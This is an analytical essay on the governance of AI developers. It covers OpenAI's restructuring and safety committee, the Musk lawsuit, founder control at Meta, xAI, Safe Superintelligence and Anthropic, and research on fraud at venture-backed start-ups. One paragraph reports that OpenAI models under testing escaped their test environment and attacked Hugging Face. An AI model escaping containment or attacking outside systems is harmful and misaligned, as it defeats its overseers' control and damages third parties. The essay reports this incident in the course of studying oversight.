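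Missing both deadlines could therefore have cost OpenAI as much as $26.6 billion while it was losing billions of dollars a year. These terms are much clearer evidence of investor influence than the events of 2023, because they put a price and a date on a change in governance. Altman also wanted the change, so the terms do not prove that investors forced it on the company. He testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

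OpenAI's first proposal, in December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The business would have become a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have received shares in it and spent the proceeds on charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes lawyers and AI safety advocates, petitioned the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, to stop the plan. Both officials supervise charities in their states, so OpenAI could not safely go ahead without their agreement.

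OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. But in a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) said that it was meeting its legal obligations and that many of the arguments in its critics' petition would "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

The restructuring closed in October 2025. Investors exchanged their stakes with capped returns for ordinary shares with no cap. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the board and held a 26% stake then worth about $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). SoftBank paid the rest of its investment in December.

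The investors evidently cared more about the cap on their returns than about who appoints the directors, since they accepted a deal that removed the cap but left the nonprofit's power of appointment in place. After November 2023, they may also have thought that the nonprofit's control posed little threat to them. The cap was the part of the original design that weakened investors' appetite for risk. The part that remains, the nonprofit's control, depends on the people on the Foundation's board.

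### What the California agreement says

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists the conditions under which the state agreed not to oppose the restructuring. It gives several powers to the Safety and Security Committee, a group of Foundation directors who oversee safety across OpenAI. The memorandum and OpenAI's own safety framework together divide authority roughly as follows.

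| Who | Main powers over safety |
|---|---|
| Foundation's board | Appoints the company's directors and can remove them; must approve changes to the mission, a sale of the company or new shares that vote on directors |
| Safety and Security Committee | Reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models; has an "effective approval right" over safety and security actions; can require safeguards or halt a release |
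| Company's board | Oversees the chief executive; must consider only the mission when it decides safety and security matters |
| Chief executive | Accepts or rejects the internal safety group's recommendations and decides whether to release a model |
| California's attorney general | Receives notice of major governance changes and of material changes to the committee's authority; meets OpenAI's leaders regularly |

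Directors of a public benefit corporation usually have to balance competing interests, but OpenAI's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests at all on safety and security. A director who voted to release a model early because a funding deadline was approaching would break the company's charter.

The committee can also halt a release that OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit, so it does not have to prove that the company broke its own rules.

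Management still makes the initial day-to-day decisions, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the committee oversight of them. The committee can stop the chief executive from releasing a model, but it does not run the tests or decide how many researchers work on them.

The Foundation's powers last only as long as it holds a special kind of share, called Class N, which its board can choose to give up. The memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but does not use that word about removing them, so going by the text alone, someone else might also be able to remove them.

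Other important terms are not public. OpenAI had to put the committee's approval right into a contract and send it to the attorney general, but Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) points out that OpenAI has never published the wording. Outsiders therefore do not know what counts as a "safety and security" action. The group also wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights would survive a stock market listing.

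### The lawsuit that could have undone it

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning the charity into a money-making business without his knowledge. While the case was pending, he also tried to buy the nonprofit. Hairsine reports Taylor's testimony that a group led by xAI made a formal offer in February 2025. Taylor said the offer surprised him because a takeover by for-profit investors seemed to contradict the lawsuit.

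The trial took place in California in the spring of 2026. Musk sought up to $150 billion for the nonprofit from OpenAI and Microsoft, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the break-up of the for-profit business (Ruwitch, 2026). On May 18, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that Musk said he would appeal.

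OpenAI kept its new structure, but the case ended before the jurors could consider whether the founders had broken their promises, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains. The court did not rule on OpenAI's safety record either. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers at the start that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". The testimony about GPT-4 Turbo and the model in India was given under oath, but some of it came from people who had fallen out with Altman, and no court has made findings on it.

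### Nearly the same people on both boards

The Foundation is supposed to supervise the company, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. A commenter on Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) counted nine people who serve on both. They include Altman and Taylor, who chairs both. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But she considers the final agreement stronger than the earlier plan, under which the nonprofit would mainly have given out grants.

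The overlap between the boards matters less in law for safety than for other decisions, because a director who sits on both must put the mission first on each when deciding safety or security questions. The objection is that the same people also worry about the company's revenue and next funding round, and may find it hard to set those concerns aside. Not For Private Gain adds that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

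The agreements with the two states are meant to address this. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, can attend the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that the Foundation needed, within a year, at least one more director who did not sit on the company's board.

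The Foundation filled that place in September 2026 with Paul Christiano, who led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he also joined the committee and observes the company's board without a vote. He also works for the US government's AI testing centre, where he stays out of model evaluations and anything else that concerns OpenAI.

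Christiano appears to have joined despite thinking the danger was serious. In his statement, he puts the risk that rapid progress in AI leads to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make that risk acceptable, and writes that his appointment neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's safety practices. He also says he owns no OpenAI shares. Some safety researchers were still unhappy. One commenter argued that ties to OpenAI had led researchers, including Christiano, to behave with less integrity in the past.

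His arrival gives the committee a second member with deep technical knowledge and no seat on the company's board. But by the commenter's count, the nine Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board still outnumber the two who do not. If the committee seriously clashed with the company, those nine could decide whether to back the committee, change its membership or reduce its authority, although the attorney general would need advance notice of a material reduction.

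### Has the committee ever used its power?

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" and had held up others by asking for more information before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back, according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain.

His answer is the best available evidence that the committee does more than approve what management proposes. He did not say which models were delayed, for how long, or what worried the committee. Management also accepted the committee's requests. If Altman agreed with the committee both times, the delays do not show what would happen if it gave an order he wanted to refuse.

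The committee has become more independent of Altman. OpenAI listed him as a member when Kolter joined in 2024, but he left that September, and OpenAI said the committee had authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The Verge Today's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* reports that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major launches.

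A committee that relies on briefings from management can have the same problem the directors complained about in 2023. The California agreement requires the company to share safety information with Kolter and to supply the Foundation with staff and other resources free of charge. However, in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any staff were assigned to help the Foundation oversee the company. The committee's members do the job part-time. When Musk's lawyers asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had its own AI safety researchers, he replied that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

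The power to halt a release may also come too late, because a model can cause harm during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was still testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the committee was overseeing its review of the incident, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI has not said whether the committee knew about earlier warning signs. The committee's remit covers model development as well as release, so it could have asked for tighter testing controls if somebody had told it about the problem.

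OpenAI later paused some training in August and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the September delay to worries among the company's researchers. The company's head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Management was willing to wait, so the delay doesn't show that the committee could have forced it to.

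The committee's power to delay a model should be easier to use than the power to dismiss the chief executive, which the board tried to use in 2023. A delay would not force 700 people to choose between their employer and its directors, and Microsoft would have little reason to offer them all jobs. But if the chief executive ignored an order to stop, the Foundation might have to go to court or replace the company's directors until it had a board willing to dismiss him. It would then face the same staff and investors as in 2023, with far more money at stake.

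## Does founder control protect safety or weaken it?

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. Directors at Meta or SpaceX would be in an even weaker position, because the founder has enough votes to replace them. Legal scholars disagree about whether this much founder control is good for a company. Their arguments are mostly about shareholders' money rather than public safety, but they also apply to safety with some changes.

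### The case for a founder nobody can remove

In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani describe a founder who believes in a plan whose value outsiders cannot check. The founder may know things that are hard to convey, or judge the same facts differently. Investors who see costs rising and no results will want to stop the plan, and they will sometimes be wrong. Control lets the founder continue. If the plan works, all shareholders gain in proportion to their holdings, so a founder can have an honest reason for wanting control. But investors lose some of their protection against a founder who is lazy, dishonest or mistaken.

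Henry Ford's early career fits this theory. He left the Henry Ford Company in 1902 after falling out with its investors, who turned it into Cadillac. By 1906 he owned most of his next company, Ford Motor, which launched the Model T in 1908.

Shareholders often find safety work hard to value, because the losses from delaying a release for more testing are visible, while the benefit may be an accident that never happens. A founder who understands the models better than the shareholders do might see a danger that they can't, and a founder with a majority of the votes can delay the release without persuading them.

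The argument that founder control protects safety holds only if the founder cares about harm to outsiders, and Goshen and Hamdani's theory gives no reason to expect that. The vision they want to protect is a business strategy that the founder expects to earn unusually high returns. Control would equally protect a plan to move recklessly fast. Voting control also doesn't fund computing power, so a founder who needs more money still has to please investors. Those investors may have let the founder keep control as part of a bargain to pursue rapid growth.

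### The case against permanent control

In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, also law professors, accept that founder control may be worth having when a company first lists, but object to control that never ends. The best person to lead a company at its listing may be a poor choice twenty years later, when the technology and the market have changed. One of their examples is Sumner Redstone, who controlled the media companies Viacom and CBS into his nineties, while people around him fought in court over his mental capacity. Ford's later career also fits their argument. He bought out his remaining shareholders in 1919, kept making the Model T until 1927, and lost the lead in the American market to General Motors.

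Founders also tend to sell shares over time while keeping their votes, so their mistakes cost them less. Suppose a founder owns a fraction *a* of the company, and a decision would reduce its value by *L* but give the founder a personal benefit worth *B*, such as fame or the pleasure of beating a rival. The founder comes out ahead if *B* is greater than *aL*. If the decision destroys $10 billion of value, a founder with half the shares loses $5 billion, but one with 5% loses only $500 million. For the same reason, founders may keep control when giving it up would help the company. If switching to one vote per share would make the company worth $100 billion more, a founder with 5% would gain $5 billion but lose the personal benefits of being in charge.

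The effect on public safety is less clear than Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument implies. Suppose that releasing a model early would add $10 billion to the company's value but put the public at risk. Refusing to release it early would cost a founder with half the shares $5 billion, but a founder with 1% only $100 million. A small stake therefore lowers the founder's personal cost of being careful as well as of wasting shareholders' money. As the stake shrinks, the founder's decisions depend more on what they want apart from money.

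Investors have not obviously suffered from founder control so far. In Jay Ritter's data, reported by Lichtenberg, technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This fits both theories, since Bebchuk and Kastiel expect the problems to come later, and founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand extra votes. Share returns also leave out most harm to third parties.

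### Meta under Mark Zuckerberg

Zuckerberg's voting control lets him resist investor pressure, and he has sometimes used that freedom to spend money on safety. In November 2017, after Russian groups had used Facebook to try to influence American voters, he told investors that extra spending on security would reduce profits and that protecting users mattered more than maximising profits. The following July, Facebook forecast slower revenue growth and rising costs, and its shares fell 19% in a day. Security spending was only part of the reason. Many chief executives would still have come under pressure to cut it, but Zuckerberg could not lose his job over it.

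On other occasions Zuckerberg appears to have overruled people who wanted more caution. Massachusetts alleged in a 2023 complaint that senior staff wanted to ban Instagram filters that imitate cosmetic surgery because they feared the filters harmed girls' mental health. He allegedly vetoed the ban in 2020, citing demand for the filters and a lack of evidence of harm.

A similar disagreement may have affected Meta's AI products. Reuters reported in August 2025 that internal rules had allowed Meta's chatbots to hold romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the rules were authentic and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Reuters also cited two people who said Zuckerberg had complained to managers that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.

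The clearest example of Zuckerberg resisting investors concerns virtual reality, on which Meta lost tens of billions of dollars after 2020. In October 2022 one shareholder, Altimeter Capital, publicly asked him to limit the spending, and the share price fell by almost two thirds that year. Zuckerberg cut jobs and other costs but kept the project. He could have defended an expensive programme of safety research just as stubbornly if he had chosen to.

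### xAI under Elon Musk

Musk has long warned about AI. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in 2024 he supported a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers. If concern about catastrophe were enough to make founder control safe, xAI should be a good example.

Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, which committed it to consider the public as well as its shareholders. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024 without announcing it, and that Musk's lawyers were still describing it as a benefit corporation a year later, in his case against OpenAI. A public-benefit commitment gives little protection if a founder can remove it, and Musk could do so because xAI, unlike OpenAI, had no charity above it, and no outside shareholder could stop him.

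xAI merged with Musk's social network X in March 2025, before SpaceX absorbed the combined company. SpaceX, where Musk held about 82% of the votes at its listing, is not a benefit corporation either. In January 2024, explaining why he wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla before making it a leader in AI, Musk described the right amount as "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned". By that standard he has far too much control at SpaceX.

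xAI had a serious safety failure just before the SpaceX merger. Around the start of 2026, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. CNN reported that Musk had been unhappy with restrictions on Grok's image generator, and that three people who worked on safety at xAI, including the head of product safety, had announced their departures in the weeks before the scandal. In February, a former employee told The Verge that "safety is a dead org at xAI", and another said that Musk regarded safety as a form of censorship.

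The former employees spoke anonymously, and people leave companies for many reasons, but the images are well documented. X restricted the feature in mid-January, after regulators in several countries opened investigations and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. So governments could pressure a founder whom no shareholder could outvote, but only after the harm had happened.

xAI's example also suggests that a founder can sincerely worry about human extinction and still dislike the everyday restrictions that safety staff propose. It is harder to say how much of the failure Musk's control caused. OpenAI has had serious incidents without a founder who controls the votes, and no developer resembles xAI in everything except Musk's power.

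### Safe Superintelligence's promise

Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. They promised that its business model would leave safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so until then it would have no launch dates or revenue targets to meet.

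CNBC reported in June 2025 that Sutskever had rejected Meta's attempt to buy the company, which investors had valued at $32 billion that spring. Gross left soon afterwards and joined Meta. Sutskever's refusal is close to the case Goshen and Hamdani have in mind, in which a founder rejects a sale to pursue a plan that outsiders cannot assess.

But the company's insulation depends on its money lasting. It raised $1 billion in 2024 and reportedly $2 billion more in 2025, partly from venture capital funds, which will eventually want a return. Sutskever has become less committed to waiting. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said the company might release something earlier, because superintelligence could take a long time or because it would be valuable for people to see powerful AI in the world. Those may be good reasons, but an earlier release would also suit investors who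 wanted revenue. The company's voting arrangements are private, so it isn't clear whether Sutskever could stay in charge if its investors turned against him.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes before its stock market listing. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the plan to give them extra votes was meant to protect them from outside shareholders. The charter that took effect with the listing separates voting power from economic ownership more thoroughly than Meta's or SpaceX's does, as shown by Anthropic's preliminary prospectus and Lichtenberg's description.

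| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors; no general vote | None |
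| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (a single share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

The general vote covers most matters put to shareholders, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning that Class A holders usually cannot affect the result "regardless of how they vote".

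Anthropic could issue any number of Class A shares without diluting its founders' 50.1% of the vote. Zuckerberg's position at Meta is slightly less secure. If Meta kept issuing one-vote shares, the holders of its ten-vote shares would eventually lose their voting majority, but the total number of shares would have to grow by almost half first.

The founders' financial stake is already small by comparison. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly 9% of the company, based on its market value and share price in its first week of trading. According to Lichtenberg, a co-founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in the Class F vote. If all seven gave away that much, they would control a majority of the general vote while owning about 0.2% of Anthropic. Bebchuk and Kastiel would regard this as an extreme case of the problem they describe.

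However, the seven have to act as a group. They are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. If a majority of them cannot agree, their company must split its votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share has no fixed end date and could last for decades, but it lapses if fewer than three of the seven remain in their company for 90 days.

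Investors lost some power over the board in this change. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, ordinary shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei as directors before the listing, and holders of the voting preferred shares elected a third director, Yasmin Razavi. Investors typically buy such preferred shares in private rounds. The founders now choose all three directors unless they disagree among themselves.

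### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The trust elects the other four of Anthropic's seven directors. Zinner, citing the final prospectus, says the trust has had the right to fill all four seats since February 2026. Reports that give a smaller number may be counting only directors in office, because one of the trust's seats was still empty in early October after Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors it chose were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis.

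An empty trust-elected seat matters because the trust's directors hold a bare majority of four of the seven seats. With only three of them and three other directors, the board could split evenly. According to loops, the chief executive, Amodei, then broke the tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He could therefore have won an ordinary vote on a release date even if every trust-elected director opposed him.

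Zinner also mentions that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. If the founders or their allies on the board can withhold that approval, the trust is guaranteed only three directors of its own choosing.

The trust has seats for five trustees, who choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must tell the board's nominating and governance committee about new appointments in advance. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, which KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* attributes to Anthropic's use of an exemption for controlled companies. Advance notice gives her a chance to object, but not a veto. Anthropic's founders also helped choose the original trustees.

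The trust's main weakness is that it acts only through the directors it elects. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's filing expressly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. If the trustees thought a model needed two more months of testing, they could advise Amodei to wait but not order him to. They would have to persuade their directors to act, or replace them with people who would.

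A decision to release a dangerous model might not reach Anthropic's directors. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" for deferring to the board on such questions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, has written authority to halt a release. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell in October 2026, but having a committee does not mean that every risky release needs its consent. Replacing directors would also probably take longer than releasing a model, which can be done in an afternoon.

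Before the listing, the charter required Anthropic to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This would give the trustees time to respond to a sale or transfer. For an ordinary release, they would depend more on what management and the directors told them, much as OpenAI's board depended on Altman.

### Who would win a dispute?

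The table shows who would probably prevail if Anthropic's founders, directors and trustees disagreed, assuming that all seven board seats are filled and that the four directors elected by the trust vote together.

| Decision | Who decides | If the parties disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Management, under the board's supervision | The board can order a delay if the question reaches it; the trustees can only advise, or replace their directors |
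| Replacing the chief executive | The board, by majority vote | The four trust-elected directors can outvote the other three |
| Electing the other three directors | Shareholders in a general vote | The founders win with 50.1%; if most of them cannot agree, the Class A votes settle it |
| Dissolving the trust | All seven co-founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders | Any one co-founder can prevent it; the trustees' consent is apparently not necessary |

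On paper, Anthropic's founders have less power than Zuckerberg or Musk. The trust's directors could lawfully dismiss Amodei, and the founders could not use their 50.1% to replace those directors. They would have to persuade the trustees to back down, or else get rid of the trust.

Reports differ on what it would take to abolish Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, partly because the rule has changed. The lawyers who helped design the trust described the original rule in an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. To protect shareholders, the rule allowed a supermajority of them to override the trustees, and the size of that supermajority would increase as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that investors might be able to change the trust without the trustees' consent. In June, Fortune (2026)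 was still describing a supermajority of investors as the trust's "kill switch."

After the listing, NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported the rule in the table, under which ending the trust requires the agreement of all seven co-founders and a majority of the shareholders who can vote. Outside investors can therefore no longer end the trust by themselves. NPR's report is the best account of the current position.

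How much the shareholder vote adds is less clear. If the founders could count their Class F share towards the majority, their 50.1% would win the vote automatically. Mowshowitz, who read the October filing, concluded that the founders could overrule the trust "with the employees", which suggests that the employees' Class E shares also count, perhaps as a separate requirement. If they don't, employees might have no way to defend the trust against a united group of founders.

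### Could founders and employees unite against the trust?

Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees might "ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". He gave the example of a dispute over whether to hold back an advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests.

The founders would have to vote unanimously against the trust, which is a real safeguard. Olah and Kaplan, for example, are both researchers, and either could save the trust by refusing to vote against it. But the trustees might give way before anyone called a vote. If they knew that all seven founders were angry and had the staff's support, they might decide that a two-month delay was not worth the risk of losing the trust.

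Nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with Altman in 2023, so an alliance between founders and staff is plausible. Anthropic's 5,300 employees also have an estimated $232 billion in shares at stake, according to NPR. This is an average of about $44 million each, or about $16 million if the total includes the founders' shares. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of this wealth would still depend on the share price.

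Tallarita expects Anthropic's share price to fall when the company makes a safety decision that hurts profits. A delay that reduced Anthropic's value by 10% would cost an employee with $16 million in shares $1.6 million, leaving $14.4 million. Many of the staff may have joined because they care about safety, so they might side with the trustees despite the loss, especially if the evidence of danger was strong. They would also be better placed than the trustees to judge that evidence.

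### The founders' pledges to give away their wealth

Each co-founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the listing. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. If they do, a 10% fall in the company's value would cost each of them about $400 million instead of $2 billion.

The pledges are weaker protection than this calculation suggests. Founders can change their minds unless they have signed a binding contract, and they still own the shares until they donate or sell them. A founder who plans to give the money to charity also still has an interest in the share price. Someone who plans to spend $16 billion on curing diseases has an unselfish reason to want $20 billion, and may find it easier to act on than greed.

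The pledges reduce one temptation, since founders who keep them will have less to spend on themselves. They don't address the wish to stay ahead of OpenAI, or the belief that Anthropic has to lead the industry to make it safer. A founder with those motives might release a model early even if they owned no shares.

### Anthropic's case for the design

In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic explains that it wanted directors to have the right incentives when the company's decisions could affect people far beyond it. Ordinary directors answer only to shareholders, who lose money if a model is late, while directors elected by the trust answer to people who wouldn't lose money from the delay. The founders' extra votes are supposed to stop outside shareholders from taking over the remaining seats or forcing through their own proposals. The company's filing describes the seven founders as "distinctly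 equipped to be stewards of our mission".

This is Goshen and Hamdani's argument applied to safety. It also partly answers Bebchuk and Kastiel, because someone other than the founders can correct a founder who goes wrong. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and would not bend to business or political pressure.

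The design partly supports that promise, because Amodei could delay a model without fearing that shareholders would vote him out. It helps less if he wants to hurry, since the trustees would have to find out in time, persuade their directors and be willing to risk a fight with the founders. Frazier called the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The gamble will grow as the founders leave. Once the Class F share lapses, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow an outsider trying to take over. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees would become the most powerful group at Anthropic. In October 2026 one seat was vacant, and the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke,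 the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. None of them is known mainly for AI research, so in a dispute over a dangerous model they would need advice from experts who do not report to the chief executive.

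## Do venture-funded and founder-led firms elsewhere behave worse?

There are too few frontier AI developers to tell how much of their conduct comes from founder control, outside money or chance. Venture capital funds have backed tens of thousands of other companies, and some have ended up in court. Court records show more about lies to investors than about dangerous products, so two accidents with self-driving cars are also worth examining.

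### How researchers counted fraud at start-ups

In *Venture Fraud*, Dyck, Fang and colleagues (2026) listed American venture-backed start-ups that had been accused of fraud. They took the names of companies and founders from PitchBook, a database of private companies, and searched for them in SEC cases, criminal cases, shareholder class actions, other lawsuits and news reports. They counted a case only if it alleged a material misrepresentation, which excluded ordinary business failure, bribery, insider trading and breaches of labour law.

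The list contains 614 companies that started in or after 2000. For 102 of them, a court had dismissed the case or there was only an allegation or investigation, so "fraud" here means alleged fraud. Dyck and colleagues have since enlarged the list to 654 companies and report the same main patterns. The figures below come from the earlier version.

Only 1.85% of venture-backed companies that had raised at least $10 million had faced a fraud case. The share committing fraud in a given year rose from 0.11% in 2003 to 0.67% in 2021, while the rate at companies owned by private equity funds fell, so tougher enforcement against private companies in general probably doesn't explain the rise. Part of the rise may come from how the sample was built, because no company in it was more than about three years old in 2003, and larger, better-funded companies face more fraud cases.

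Many frauds never come to light, and people look harder at some companies than at others. Dyck and colleagues tried to limit this problem by keeping dismissed lawsuits in their sample, since courts often dismiss cases on procedural grounds without deciding whether the accusation was true. They also studied when a fraud began rather than when somebody discovered it, and adjusted for a company's size, valuation and secrecy, which affect how likely outsiders are to notice a fraud or sue over it. The results were similar when they left out the dismissed cases and news allegations.

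### Do venture-backed companies commit more fraud?

Newly listed companies offer the fairest comparison, since they all face similar disclosure rules and scrutiny. Dyck and colleagues examined 4,094 American IPOs and counted class actions, excluding dismissed cases, over conduct that allegedly began within two years of the listing. About 8.6% of the venture-backed companies faced such a suit, compared with 3.4% of the others.

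Some of that difference reflects the kinds of company that venture capital funds choose. The gap was 4.4 percentage points among companies in the same industry and IPO year, after adjusting for assets and revenue growth. That is 54% of the average rate for the 1,707 companies compared, which is the source of the study's headline figure.

The comparison still has a weakness, because venture-backed companies might attract more lawsuits even if they were equally honest. Lawyers usually file these class actions after a sharp fall in the share price, and venture-backed companies probably have more volatile shares than other companies of the same size.

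Dyck and colleagues say that the gap comes mainly from IPOs after 2012, when founders had gained power over their investors. Their estimates only weakly support this. The gap was 4.5 points for IPOs from 2002 to 2012 and 4.3 points for those from 2013 to 2023. Only the later figure is statistically significant, but the earlier one is much less precise because it is based on 501 companies rather than 1,206. Venture-backed companies may well have had the same problem before founders gained this power.

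### Which companies commit fraud?

The evidence on founder control comes from comparing venture-backed companies with one another. Dyck and colleagues followed 78,852 of them from founding and looked for features that predicted when a fraud would begin. The table shows how much the chance of fraud starting in a given year differed from the average.

| Feature | Difference in the chance of fraud |
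|---|---|
| Executives control the board | 88% higher |
| Investors own 10 percentage points less of the company | 22% higher |
| 10 percentage points more of the money came with a liquidation preference above the amount invested | 15% higher |
| One more investor | 8.4% higher |
| 10 percentage points more of the investors are not independent venture capital funds | 8.4% higher |
| A single founder | 18% higher |
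| 10 percentage points more of the founders had started a company before | 3.1% higher |

The founders' education and sex had small effects that were not reliable, and their age made almost no difference.

The 88% is a small difference in absolute terms. In an average year, fraud began at about seven in every 10,000 companies, and executive control of the board was associated with about six more per 10,000. That average includes every company, although nearly three quarters of the yearly records had no information about the board.

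Within individual companies, too, fraud was more likely to begin in years when executives controlled the board than in other years. A founder's fixed character cannot explain this difference, but other changes at the company could. For example, a start-up that is suddenly in demand can refuse to give investors board seats and also has more reason to exaggerate its results.

Together, the five governance measures explained 5.6 times as much of the variation in fraud as the five founder traits did. But even the governance measures explained less than 0.02% of the variation, as one might expect with such a rare event, so they would be of little use for predicting which companies will commit fraud. The founder traits are also crude, since PitchBook records where a founder studied but not whether the founder is honest or reckless. The study therefore doesn't show that the character of founders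 like Musk or Amodei is unimportant.

In this research, a board is "founder-controlled" if executives hold more than half the seats, or exactly half when investors hold fewer. Neither Anthropic nor Meta meets that definition. Executives hold two of Anthropic's seven seats, and outsiders hold most of Meta's, although they need Zuckerberg's votes to keep their seats. A result for newly listed companies is more relevant to both. Venture-backed companies that listed with dual-class shares were 80% more likely to face a fraud suit, and control of the board before the IPO was associated with a 42% higher chance.

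Optimistic investors may also be part of the problem. Companies were more likely to commit fraud later if they first raised venture money when valuations in their industry were high. A one-standard-deviation increase in those valuations was associated with a 27% higher rate of fraud. A company's own valuation was also a strong predictor. Dyck and colleagues attribute this to pressure to meet high expectations, though they acknowledge that valuable companies are also more attractive to sue. If the pressure is real, AI developers should feel it strongly, since only extraordinary growth could justify the prices investors have paid for their shares.

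The researchers describe their predictions as "correlational and not causal", because founders and investors choose the terms of their deals. In a summary for the ECGI, a European corporate governance institute, they go further and call venture fraud "the predictable outcome of a market" that has made founders harder to monitor. This may be right, but nobody has tested it by assigning board seats to founders at random.

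### How founders gained control of boards

The shift in power from investors to executives is well documented. In *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, Ewens and Malenko (2025) traced the boards of 7,780 American start-ups from 2002 to 2017, using regulatory filings that name each director. After the second funding round, investors controlled 60% of boards at companies that first raised venture capital in 2003, but only about 25% at those that first raised it in 2013. Executives' control almost doubled over the same period.

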